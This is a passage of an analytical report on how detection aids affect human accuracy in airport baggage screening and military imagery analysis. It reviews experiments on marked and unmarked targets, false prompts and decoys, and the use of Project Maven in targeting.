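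Plain bags, those with little clutter, had a far larger effect. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left them out, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. That would lower the airport's TIP hit rate of 88% to about 78%, almost the same as the 79% in the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. The match may be a coincidence, but both results suggest that the TIP score is too high mainly because the software puts many threats in plain bags, where they are easier to see than in the cluttered bag a bomber would choose.

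TIP scores are better suited to comparing screeners who see the same image library, or to tracking one group while image difficulty stays the same, than to estimating how many real threats a screener would find. A screener who detects 90% of projected threats may find a different share of real ones, because the real rate depends on what the attacker brings and how well it is hidden. An airport therefore cannot correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 10 points. Covert test rates have the same limitation, since they depend on how hard the auditors make the tests.

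Projecting more of the threats into bags would make the scores more realistic. But Riz à Porta and colleagues advise airports to keep projecting some onto trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking for threats there. If an airport can use whole prepared images, its staff can inspect them beforehand and remove the unconvincing ones.

### What the score hides when screeners have a detector

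The X-ray machines in the 2025 study had no automated explosives detection, so the results describe people who searched without help. When screeners work with a detector, two different ways of working can produce the same hit rate. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Screener who relies on the marks | Screener who searches every bag equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate on marked threats | 95% | 86% |
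| Hit rate on unmarked threats | 50% | 86% |
| Overall, if the detector marks 80% of threats | 86% | 86% |
| Overall, if the detector marks 40% of threats | 68% | 86% |

The two screeners have the same overall hit rate as long as the detector works well. If attackers switch to an item the detector often misses, the first screener's hit rate falls by 18 points. An airport that recorded only overall hit rates would have no warning of this drop.

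The effect of TIP also depends on whether the detector marks the projected threats. If the software adds a threat after the detector has analysed the bag, the detector cannot mark it, and almost every mark that screeners see is a false alarm. The score would then measure how well screeners search without help, but they would learn from the feedback that marks are worthless. If the software instead put a mark on every projection, screeners would learn to trust the marks, and the airport would never find out what they miss when the detector fails.

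To measure reliance, an airport would need to project some threats with marks and some without, and record which were which. The software should choose at random which threats to leave unmarked, because the threats a detector misses may also be harder for people to see. The airport would then compare hit rates on the unmarked threats with hit rates on similar threats at checkpoints where the detector is switched off. If the hit rate is lower with the detector on, screeners are probably searching less carefully because they expect it to mark the threats. To measure how readily screeners accept false marks, the airport would need prepared images of harmless bags, which cabin TIP cannot use.

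Unmarked projections would accumulate slowly for each screener. If the software left 20% unmarked, a screener who saw 345 projections in six months would see 69 without a mark. At the average rates in the 2025 study, a score based on 69 projections has a reliability of about 0.56, and reaching 0.8 would take a year and a half. Together, 400 screeners would see 27,600 unmarked projections in six months, easily enough to show whether the group had come to depend on the detector.

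## Direct tests of machine aid in military image interpretation

Airports can use threat image projection to measure screeners' performance at work, but the experiments on military images described here took place in laboratories or online, and only one tested serving imagery analysts. Accurate aids usually helped, while inaccurate ones had little effect or made performance worse. In one experiment, a detector cut the time for a wide-area search from about 57 hours to 42 minutes. The serving analysts found more targets with an accurate aid, but they also raised more false alarms and were not clearly better at telling targets from other objects.

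### Prompts on radar images of a missile launcher

After the 1991 Gulf War, there was no evidence that American forces had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, which could drive off within three to five minutes of firing. The US Air Force wanted software to help aircrews find such vehicles in time. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), reports a test of such software on images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path.

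Every image contained a Scud launcher, a German truck with a similar layout and a communications van. The vehicles stood on open ground, on a road beside a line of trees, or among scattered pines and bushes. Twelve volunteers at an Air Force base clicked where they thought the launcher was. None had used radar in operations, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with such images.

Each volunteer judged 180 images twice, once with four prompts on each image and once without prompts. The prompts came from real detection software, which marked the launcher on two thirds of the images. On the rest, all four prompts were false.

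The volunteers found the launcher on 79% of the images both with and without prompts, and took about as long either way. Anyone who chose only among the marked places could have been right on at most 67% of the images, so the volunteers did better alone than they could have by following the software. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people who outperformed the machine usually gained from working with it, but these volunteers did not.

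Only their confidence rose, from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale. Among the scattered pines it rose from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. See and colleagues count the added confidence as a benefit, because operators have to make decisions even in difficult conditions. But an analyst who is more confident without being more accurate may also be less likely to ask for a second image.

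The average hides large differences between images.

| Places marked | Open ground | Tree line | Scattered pines | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts shown | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four false prompts | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher, truck and two false places | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| All three vehicles and one false place | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

See and colleagues conclude that people did worse with entirely false prompts than with no aid, but the table gives a reason to doubt this. The top row covers all the images, while each of the other rows covers a different third. On open ground, the volunteers were right every time when all the prompts were false, but only 86% of the time when all three vehicles had prompts. False prompts are unlikely to have helped more than correct ones, so the images in the two rows probably differed in difficulty.

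Near trees, the bias may have been in the opposite direction. The software probably missed the launcher on some images because the launcher was hard to see, and people would have struggled with those images anyway. The volunteers judged every image without prompts as well, so the researchers could have compared aided and unaided results for each third of the images, but they did not report that comparison. The finding of no overall gain is more reliable because it is based on the same images with and without prompts.

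### How many false prompts are too many?

See and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments on this question. In one from 1986, people picked out the right target on a radar image 67% of the time without help. They did no better with an aid that made three false prompts per image, but reached 90% with one false prompt and 93% with none. In another, from 1980, the aid always marked the target and added one, four or eight false prompts. Performance improved significantly only with one false prompt. Participants found more than four false prompts distracting, but they were also uneasy when there were very few.

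See and colleagues concluded from this work that an aid is most useful if it marks at least 70% of targets with no more than four false prompts per image. The old mammography software would have met both criteria, yet it gave American radiologists little or no benefit.

A limit on false prompts per image is a poor guide unless the prevalence of targets is also known. In both the 1980 experiment and See and colleagues' experiment, every image contained a target, so four false prompts per image meant four per target. If only one image in 1,000 contained a target, the same software would make about 4,000 false prompts for each target.

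### Expert analysts who knew the aid's reliability

In *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2015) tested 12 expert radar image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image showed 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, in arrangements based on common combat doctrine. The analysts marked every object they considered a target.

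The researchers simulated three aids that placed red rectangles around suspected targets. The rectangles were on real targets 80% of the time with the best aid, and 50% and 33% of the time with the others. These "reliability" figures, which the analysts knew, are the positive predictive values of the prompts. The analysts judged 12 images with each aid and mirror images of the same scenes without it, so the two sets were about equally hard.

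The next table gives the average rates without and with each aid, with d′ calculated from those averages.

| Prompts that were correct | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% → 71% | 18% → 27% | 1.12 → 1.16 |
| 50% | 69% → 69% | 24% → 23% | 1.22 → 1.21 |
| 33% | 66% → 52% | 26% → 21% | 1.06 → 0.87 |

The analysts reported more real targets and more false ones with the best aid, and fewer of both with the worst. Setter and colleagues conclude that the aid's reliability changed the analysts' criterion for reporting a target, not their ability to identify one. Their d′ values are higher than those in the table, presumably because they calculated them separately before averaging. The differences in d′ between aids were small and not significant, and their direction is unclear because the signs of the published differences contradict the columns beside them.

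Twelve analysts with 12 images per aid are too few to rule out a moderate gain in d′. Still, prompts that are right 80% of the time are informative, and experts who used them well should have become better at separating targets from other objects. The analysts may already have been able to recognise the objects that the aid marked. They may also have treated a reliable aid as a reason to report more objects in general. Separate results for marked and unmarked objects would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers published only combined rates.

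With the worst aid, the analysts missed about a fifth of the targets they found without it. This loss matters more in practice because, when targets are rare, even a good detector's prompts can be right far less than a third of the time. An analyst who knows this may become too reluctant to report anything, including targets the detector has marked correctly.

Setter and colleagues suggest that an aid should give a confidence level for each object. Analysts could then lower their criterion for the objects most likely to be targets and keep it high for the others, which would raise the hit rate without adding many false alarms. Graded marks based on the same idea helped untrained people in other search experiments. Spain (2009), a dissertation experiment with 115 participants and simulated radar images, found that participants' trust in an aid and compliance with it depended on the confidence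 level given and on whether the aid was an "expert" or a "novice" system. An aid with badly calibrated confidence levels could therefore mislead analysts more than one that gives none.

### Identifying a target

Aids have produced more consistent gains when people had to identify an object. In experiments from 1990 and 1991, described by See and colleagues, people identified seven classes of ship on infrared images. The aid suggested a class and was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. In the first experiment, people did better with the aid at every level of accuracy. In the second, which set time limits of two to eight seconds, only the 70% and 90% aids made a significant difference, and the 90% aid saved just 0.3 seconds per decision.

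Even the worst aid, which was right half the time, could help anyone who was unsure, because a random guess among seven ships would be right only one time in seven.

In a 1996 experiment with silhouettes of targets and other objects, whether more detail from the aid helped people depended on the aid's accuracy. People did best when an accurate aid, which marked 10% of the harmless objects, showed its three closest matches for each object. When the aid marked 40% of the harmless objects, the same display gave the worst aided results.

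See and colleagues also describe a 1991 experiment with infrared images of seven types of ship, distorted to three degrees, and an aid that was right 60% or 90% of the time. People did better with the aid at both levels of accuracy and every degree of distortion, and they gained most when the aid was accurate and the image badly distorted. But when an aid is usually right, people can do better on average and still do worse on the images where it is wrong.

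A detector can influence identification even if it never names the target. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* describes an experiment in which 28 soldiers looked for human figures in a virtual environment. The detector improved detection, especially at night. In some conditions it was more likely to mark hostile figures than friendly ones, and in others the reverse. This bias affected how readily the soldiers called a marked figure hostile. The soldiers viewed a scene around them rather than images from above, but an analyst could make the same kind of inference. If a detector finds tanks more easily than lorries, its mark on a blurred vehicle is a hint that it is a tank.

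### Searching the Chinese coast for missile sites

An experiment at the University of Missouri came closer to the work of a satellite imagery analyst, who may have to search a huge area for a few targets. Participants looked for surface-to-air missile sites in ten areas on China's southeastern coast, each one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. A public list included 14 sites in these areas, and the participants found two more, for a total of 16.

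Three students searched the images unaided. They had 500 to 900 hours' experience mapping features on satellite images, but had never looked for missile sites. Each spent 40 to 80 hours searching and found 12 to 15 of the sites.

For the aided search, the researchers trained a neural network on images of 94 other Chinese sites. The work then went as follows:

1. The network examined overlapping pieces of the satellite images and kept those it was at least 99% confident contained a site.
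2. A second program grouped neighbouring detections into candidate sites, discarded isolated detections and ranked the candidates.
3. A person looked at each candidate in turn and accepted or rejected it.

The people therefore saw only 0.15% of the area that the network processed. Four people with no experience of analysing satellite images took an average of 42 minutes. The unaided students had needed about 57 hours for the same area, roughly 80 times as long. Both groups scored about 90% on F1, a measure that combines the share of sites found with the share of reports that were correct.

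Differences between the seven people could not plausibly explain an 80-fold gap in time, but the 42 minutes exclude the computer's own time and the work of assembling the training images. The result for accuracy is much weaker because no novice searched without the network and none of the three students used it. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the network improved anyone's accuracy.

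Two more experienced people also used the network, and each found 15 of the 16 sites without a false alarm. One of them helped write the study and had prepared the training material from the public list, which included 14 of the 16 sites, so his score is not a fair test.

The published rates imply that the four novices together missed nine sites out of a possible 64. In five of these misses, a novice looked at the site and rejected it. The other four misses were all of the same site, which none of the novices saw. The network had detected it with 99.999% confidence, but the grouping program discarded it because the network had marked no neighbouring pieces.

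The researchers had a good reason to discard isolated detections. In tests, the network falsely marked 1.6% of image pieces without a site. At that rate, a search of 19.7 million pieces would produce about 315,000 false detections. But the filter became part of the detector, and a site it discarded was lost just as if the network had missed it. A test of the network alone would have counted this site as found.

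The researchers knew about the discarded site because it was already on the list or the unaided students had found it. If both the unaided students and the network missed another site, it would not appear among the 16. The network also skipped about 5.5% of the land because the images there were too coarse. A missile site is an easy target by military standards because it stays in one place and forms a distinctive pattern, while a single launcher can move or hide under a net.

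### When the aid is usually right

The Missouri reviewers had to reject most of what the network showed them, so they could assume that it had made many mistakes. A more accurate aid gives people less practice at catching errors. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues studied this at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*. They wanted to know how such aids would affect inspectors and analysts who monitor nuclear facilities, partly through satellite images.

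In the main task, participants looked for a grey letter T with an exactly centred crossbar among similar shapes on a cloudy background. A simulated aid drew boxes around supposed Ts and was correct on 50% to 95% of the images. None of the tasks used satellite images, and most participants worked online.

Without an aid, participants were right on 79% of the images. All the aids improved on this, even the one that was right only half the time, and more accurate aids brought larger gains. Even the least accurate aid could help because its boxes showed participants where to look, whereas a yes-or-no answer that was wrong half the time would be nearly worthless. Participants could check a marked letter at a glance, and when the mark was correct they didn't have to search.

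As the aid became more accurate, participants answered faster and noticed fewer of its mistakes. They had most trouble with unmarked targets, often missing more than half of them. Finding an unmarked T required searching the whole image, while rejecting a false mark required inspecting only one letter. The mammogram readers in the AuntMinnie report showed the same weakness.

Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting a detector to miss fewer targets at the cost of more false marks, because people can correct false marks more easily. This is good advice when targets are common, as they were in the experiment. Unaided participants' accuracy (90% on images without a T, 72% on images with one and 79% overall) implies that about 60% of the images contained a T. In a screening programme or a search of open desert, where targets are rare, a lower threshold would mostly add false marks, as the old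 mammography software did. Gastelum and colleagues also warn that people may start to ignore an aid that makes too many false marks.

In a second task, participants looked for the curved cooling towers of power stations in photographs taken mostly from the ground. Correct marks helped both nuclear experts and novices. Wrong marks made novices do worse than they did without aid, but the small group of experts did no worse. This is encouraging for trained analysts, but cooling towers are easy for an expert to recognise. When a task is hard even for experts, wrong marks may mislead them too, as wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

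When an aid is easier to follow, its errors can do more harm. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people look for objects in a room, some of them with cues in a headset. For some participants, 17% of the cues were wrong. An arrow pointing to the object was among the most helpful cues when it was correct, but people were more likely to follow it without checking when it was wrong.

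### West Point cadets and civilians

The largest test with military participants used a survey. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets answered in 2025, and the civilian answers came from a 2022 survey.

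Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct. They also described the adviser as either having completed extensive testing or still being tested.

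The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see all the features they needed.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Received correct advice and did not switch, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

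The last row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times the civilians' (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.8, calculated from the published coefficient). So the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they acknowledge that their design cannot prove this. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The civilians did little better than chance in the practice rounds, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

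The third row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice from a machine, and conclude that cadets are as prone to it as civilians. But they count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The 516 cadet trials in this analysis are almost exactly the number of easier trials with AI advice that the design would produce. They therefore seem to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer, received advice that agreed and had nothing to change. If so, much of the 44% is not aversion at all. (The paper's overall switching rates are inconsistent too. For cadets they are 14% in a table and 6.5% in the text.)

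The cadets switched nearly twice as often after advice from a well-tested source (8.5%) as after advice from one still in testing (4.6%), while the civilians switched about equally often after either. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The difference shows that cadets paid attention to how the source was described. But both kinds of source were equally likely to be right, so the experiment could not show whether cadets can learn from experience how far to trust a machine.

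Kahn and colleagues present their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Setter and colleagues had already measured how an imperfect aid changed serving analysts' decisions, though they didn't use the term "automation bias". The two experiments tested very different skills. The Israeli analysts picked out several targets on radar images, a task close to their usual work. The cadets, future officers with no particular training in image interpretation, judged one aircraft at a time and didn't have to search for anything. Their survey took about 12 minutes and earned them a small bonus in a course.

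The survey also tested only errors of commission, in which a person accepts a wrong answer from the machine. The adviser always identified a side when it gave advice, so the survey could not test whether cadets overlook targets that the machine fails to flag. An analyst who searches images of open desert with a detector will spend most of the time on images it has not marked, and the cadets' results do not show how carefully that analyst will look at them.

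## Which civilian findings apply to military imagery analysts

American imagery analysts now use detectors on a large scale. The armed forces have published figures on how fast analysts work with detectors, but not on how many targets they find with and without them, so civilian studies have to fill much of the gap. Analysts will probably neglect places the detector leaves unmarked, as radiologists tend to do. The extra cancers found in the MASAI trial are a poorer guide, because an enemy, unlike a tumour, can deliberately disguise targets from the software. An enemy who learns what a detector misses can cause analysts to find fewer targets with it than without it.

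### How analysts use detectors now

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video that it had too few people to watch. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains that the name now covers two main products. The first, NGA Maven, detects objects in imagery and is run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the American government. The second, Maven Smart System, was built by the data company Palantir and puts detections on a map alongside intelligence from other sources.

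*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the software finds possible targets in satellite images or live drone video and draws a yellow box around each. The user can check the label, look at other information about the same place, choose a weapon, order a strike and watch the result, all in one program. In 2024, the American command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into it.

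Detectors also affect where analysts look. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity as one of Maven's uses. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of Maxar's images. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts, so nobody will ever look at most of the images, even with a detector.

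Analysts can also look at the images first and use a detector afterwards. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that human reviewers normally look over a preselected target in the day or two before a strike and ask for a computer comparison of the images if they notice something odd. As in mammography when readers see prompts only on request, the computer can't help with a change that nobody has noticed.

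Adoption of automated detectors is uneven. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, wrote in January 2026 that American agencies still rely mostly on people to scan images and identify objects by hand (Pierson, in *Sensing the Threat*). Yet NGA Maven had 20,000 active users by May 2025, according to Breaking Defense, and NATO's version of Maven Smart System became fully operational on 22 June 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Both accounts can be true, because many users consult the map but never search an image.

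The published results concern speed and volume. The United States used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to CSIS. CSIS estimates that the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, a figure that Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) repeats. The head of NGA said analysts had sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision (Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*). None of these figures measures how many targets the analysts missed or how many marks were wrong. CSIS writes that the system speeds up decisions without a loss of rigour, but gives no measure of accuracy to support this.

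In Bloomberg figures from 2024, one of the few public measures, repeated on the news site Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, or 30% in snow. Today's models are probably better, but the drop in snow shows how much a detector's accuracy can vary with conditions.

### Three jobs compared

| | Mammography | Baggage screening | Military imagery |
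|---|---|---|---|
| Known set of targets? | Yes, a few signs of cancer | Partly, since bombs can be homemade | Partly, since equipment changes |
| Prevalence | 5 to 7 cancers per 1,000 women | Unknown for real bombs; simulated threats in 1% to 4% of bags | From dozens in one image to none in thousands |
| Stable image conditions? | Yes, standard views and machines | Standard machines, unpredictable contents | No, they vary with sensor, angle, weather, season and terrain |
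| Opponent | None | May hide a weapon | Hides targets and may plant decoys |
| Time per image | About half a minute in one study | Seconds | Seconds for live video, hours for a wide search |
| Other sources | Earlier mammograms, then further tests | Hand search, test for traces of explosive | Other sensors, intercepted signals, reports from people |
| Later knowledge of the truth | Soon after a recall; months or years after a miss | Within minutes of an alarm; almost never after a miss | Sometimes after a strike, often never |
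| Cost of a miss | Later diagnosis, sometimes death | Usually small, very rarely an aircraft | From a lost opportunity to an attack on friendly forces |
| Cost of a false alarm | Worry, tests, sometimes a biopsy | A few minutes | An analyst's time or, if a strike follows, civilian lives |

The military entries for prevalence and time are rough because imagery agencies don't publish those figures. The last row affects how much weight each civilian result deserves. A woman with a suspicious mammogram has more tests before surgery, and a screener's colleague opens a suspicious bag before anyone arrests its owner. Other people may also check an analyst's call, but a commander sometimes has to act on it before anyone has seen the target up close. Accepting a wrong mark can therefore do far more harm in military work than it usually does in a clinic or at an airport.

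### Targets without a mark: likely to transfer

People neglected unmarked targets when using crude mammography software, when using modern AI, and in Sandia's letter-search task, so the cause does not seem specific to X-rays. Skipping unmarked places is usually safe, and it becomes safer as the detector improves.

Live video probably makes the problem worse. A radiologist can go back to the unmarked part of a mammogram, but a vehicle at one edge of a drone's video may leave the frame while the operator studies a box drawn by the detector at the other edge.

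Analysts who know a place well should be less prone to neglect what the detector leaves unmarked. *Human-On-The-Loop*, by Arthur, Ayers and colleagues, most of them NGA staff, describes how an analyst builds up a mental picture of an area by looking at it repeatedly. Someone who counts the aircraft at the same airfield every morning will notice an empty parking space whether or not the software marks anything. Neglect is therefore likely to be worst in searches of wide, unfamiliar areas, where agencies also need detectors most.

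Setter and colleagues ran the only experiment with serving analysts, but they did not publish separate results for marked and unmarked targets, so it can't confirm any of this.

### Wrong marks: conditional

Whether analysts accept wrong marks will depend on how easily they can check them. Sandia's volunteers could check a mark by looking at one letter, but radiologists who received a wrong BI-RADS category had no check that simple. Analysts using a military detector can face either kind of task. They can usually see whether a box contains a vehicle, but telling a T-72 tank from the newer T-90 is much harder, and Pierson points out that targeting may require it.

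Checking also takes time. In May 2025, the head of NGA said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Mammogram readers in the eye-tracking study spent 25 to 34 seconds per case, so 72 seconds should be enough to study one box, but it leaves little time to consult other sources.

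An Army officer told Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, that he agreed with the system with a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus (2026) reviews her book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the officer had begun as a sceptic and could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. His account shows that he agreed quickly, but not whether the marks were right. If nearly all of them were, he was right to accept nearly all of them, but someone working at that speed is unlikely to catch the exceptions.

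Maven's first users had the opposite reaction. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the software sent to Somalia analysed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off. It also marked everything it recognised. The analysts soon stopped using it. A project member who knew their work then came to help them adjust it, and during a live raid it marked a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. These analysts did not automatically trust the software, and they seem to have behaved like the airport screeners who dismissed most alarms from a detector that was usually wrong. The danger of uncritical acceptance should grow as detectors improve.

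A correct mark can also lead to a bad decision. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance was focused on his compound, and Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human watchers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the American military rejected his claim.

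The mark correctly identified a vehicle, but if the survivor's account is true, the vehicle was not a valid target. Breast radiologists face a milder form of this problem when they find a real tumour that would never have caused harm. A detector's error rates don't include such mistakes, because they measure only whether the marked object was present.

Some detections may now reach users in a summary instead of as boxes on an image. According to CSIS, a former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. A user who reads the summary may not see which detections it used, and would have trouble catching a wrong one. In the mammography and baggage experiments, people saw the machine's output for the image in front of them, so those experiments offer little guidance on such summaries.

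### Miscues and decoys: conditional

Swiss screeners who saw miscues found fewer knives, perhaps because some stopped searching once they had dealt with the mark. A screener gives one verdict per bag, so stopping early can feel reasonable. An analyst who must list every vehicle at a depot can't stop at the first mark, and so is probably less vulnerable to this error. An analyst searching a coastline for any sign of a missile launcher is in a situation closer to the screener's.

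In baggage screening, miscues (marks in the wrong place) are accidental, and rare enough that they would probably lower knife detection by about one percentage point. An army can cause them on purpose by standing an inflatable launcher in the open and hiding the real one under a net nearby. If a miscue lowers detection of the real target by 16 points, as the baggage experiment suggested, and half of all launchers have a decoy beside them, overall detection would fall by 8 points.

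That loss of 16 points is uncertain even for knives. A good decoy might also draw an analyst's attention even if the detector didn't mark it. The civilian work is a reason to worry about decoys, but it can't show how much of the damage would come from the detector.

### Harm to the strongest analysts: unlikely

In the London re-analysis, prompts seemed to hinder the best film readers. This finding probably doesn't apply to military imagery analysts, because it was based on only six people and may have been due to chance. Later evidence mostly contradicts it. Very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than others did, and most of the radiologists in MASAI were experienced.

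More broadly, one detector should help some analysts more than others, depending on which targets each analyst misses. A specialist in missile units may gain nothing from a detector that marks missile launchers but a lot from one that marks ships.

Agencies also have to consider how analysts become skilled. Arthur and colleagues argue that analysts learn to recognize faint signs of activity by constantly examining images, and that those who process fewer images will become less sensitive to these signs. This is plausible, but no experiment described here lasted long enough to test it. The mammography findings don't rule it out, because MASAI's radiologists continued to read large numbers of images with low scores.

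### Sorting: the time saved will transfer, the extra finds may not

A detector that chooses which images people look at will almost certainly save them work, as it did in MASAI and in the Missouri search for missile sites. Sorting images this way may also help analysts find more targets, but only under some conditions, and military planners should not use MASAI's 29% gain in cancer detection as an estimate.

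MASAI's score worked because its designers knew which of many earlier mammograms had contained cancer, and because mammograms change little from one year to the next. The researchers could also check how many cancers had low scores, whereas an imagery agency rarely learns what its low-scoring images contained. An opponent will also try to make images of its forces score low. Fixed installations such as air-defence sites are most like the mammography case, because they stay in place and have a recognisable layout, and mobile launchers are least like it.

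Pierson uses radiology to argue that agencies should let machines search first and make manual scanning the exception. Radiologists have gained from dividing the work differently, as she says, but the best trial supports a more cautious change than she proposes. In both MASAI and PRAIM, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so neither study shows what happens when nobody looks at images a machine rates as empty.

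Her proposal is stronger where images would otherwise go unread. If an agency can look at only one image in a thousand, choosing it with a detector is very likely better than choosing it by habit or at random. A screening service that hides an image from its radiologists, by contrast, loses a reading that would have taken place. The argument is much weaker for the few important sites that analysts already examine every day.

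### Good test results that fade in routine use: likely to transfer

The old mammography software did well in the studies behind its approval and then failed to help in American clinics. Military detectors will probably show a similar gap, possibly a wider one. A test on stored images leaves out new terrain, bad weather and long stretches without a target, and it can't include camouflage not yet invented. Pierson warns that models trained on fixed data soon become outdated as adversaries modify their equipment, and that the usual approval process leaves a model unchanged after purchase. A breast cancer detector becomes outdated more slowly because tumours don't change in response to it.

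NGA invites companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation process (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, 2026). Like the European tests of baggage detectors, this process evaluates the machine but not the people who use it. Arthur and colleagues recommended assessing the quality of the decisions that people and machines reach together, which is closer to what a commander needs to know.

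### When camouflage defeats the detector

An enemy's camouflage can make an aid harmful even though the aid still marks some targets correctly. The figures in this example are invented. Unaided analysts find 80% of the targets that the detector would mark and 60% of those it would miss. With the detector switched on, they find 95% of the marked targets and 45% of the unmarked ones. If m is the share of targets that the detector marks, the analysts' overall sensitivity is

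with the detector: 0.95m + 0.45(1 − m)

without it: 0.80m + 0.60(1 − m)

| Share of targets the detector marks | Found with the detector | Found without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 78% | +12 |
| 70% | 80% | 74% | +6 |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | 66% | −6 |
| 10% | 50% | 62% | −12 |

Suppose the detector marks 90% of targets when it enters service. Analysts find 90% of targets with it and would find 78% without it, so it is worth having. The enemy then changes its camouflage, and the detector marks only 50% of targets. Analysts now find 70% with or without it. If the detector marks only 30%, analysts miss six more of every 100 targets with it than without it.

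The break-even point depends only on how much the aid gains on marked targets and loses on unmarked ones:

break-even share = loss / (gain + loss)

Here the gain and the loss are both 15 points, so the break-even share is 50%. If the loss were 25 points, the difference that Alberdi and colleagues found for unmarked cancers, the share would rise to about 63%. If the loss were only 5 points, it would fall to 25%. An agency can therefore protect itself by improving how analysts search unmarked areas, as well as by buying a better detector.

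Analysts may not notice that the detector has got worse, because without outside evidence they can't tell missed targets from targets that have left. For example, a worse detector might cut the number of targets they report from 90 out of 100 to 70. The number would also fall to about 70 if the detector worked as well as before and 22 of the targets had driven away.

The example assumes that analysts keep trusting the detector. If warned, they could avoid the harm by switching it off or by searching every image as carefully as they would without it. The example also assumes that each group of targets stays equally hard for people to find. Netting that hides a vehicle from the software will often hide it from people too, which lowers the figures in both columns, but the break-even point stays the same if the gain and loss do. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which decoys would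 increase.

Weather can have the same effect without any enemy effort. If the 2024 figures for tanks had measured the share of targets marked, snow would have cut that share from 60% to 30%. At the rates in this example, the aid would go from adding three percentage points to subtracting six.

### Do training and other sources protect analysts?

The West Point survey gives some reason to expect soldiers to handle detectors well. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues also asked whether AI is more accurate than people. Civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7. NGA is also setting up a course to teach developers and users about the risks of AI. According to Pierson, analysts are personally accountable for their judgments and often hold software to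 a higher standard than they hold colleagues. She sees this as an obstacle to adoption, but it is also a reason to expect careful checking.

Analysts can also check an image against other kinds of sources, which radiologists mostly can't do. A radiologist and a detector look at the same mammogram, so dense tissue can mislead both. If a net hides a launcher from a camera, the crew's radio signals may still reveal it. A separate source like this adds more than a second reading of the same image, because its errors are less likely to match those of the first. Maven Smart System puts many such sources on one screen, which should make them easier to use.

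But other sources protect analysts better against wrong marks than against missing ones. An analyst can check a marked location against other sources, but has no reason to check an unmarked one unless another source has already flagged it.

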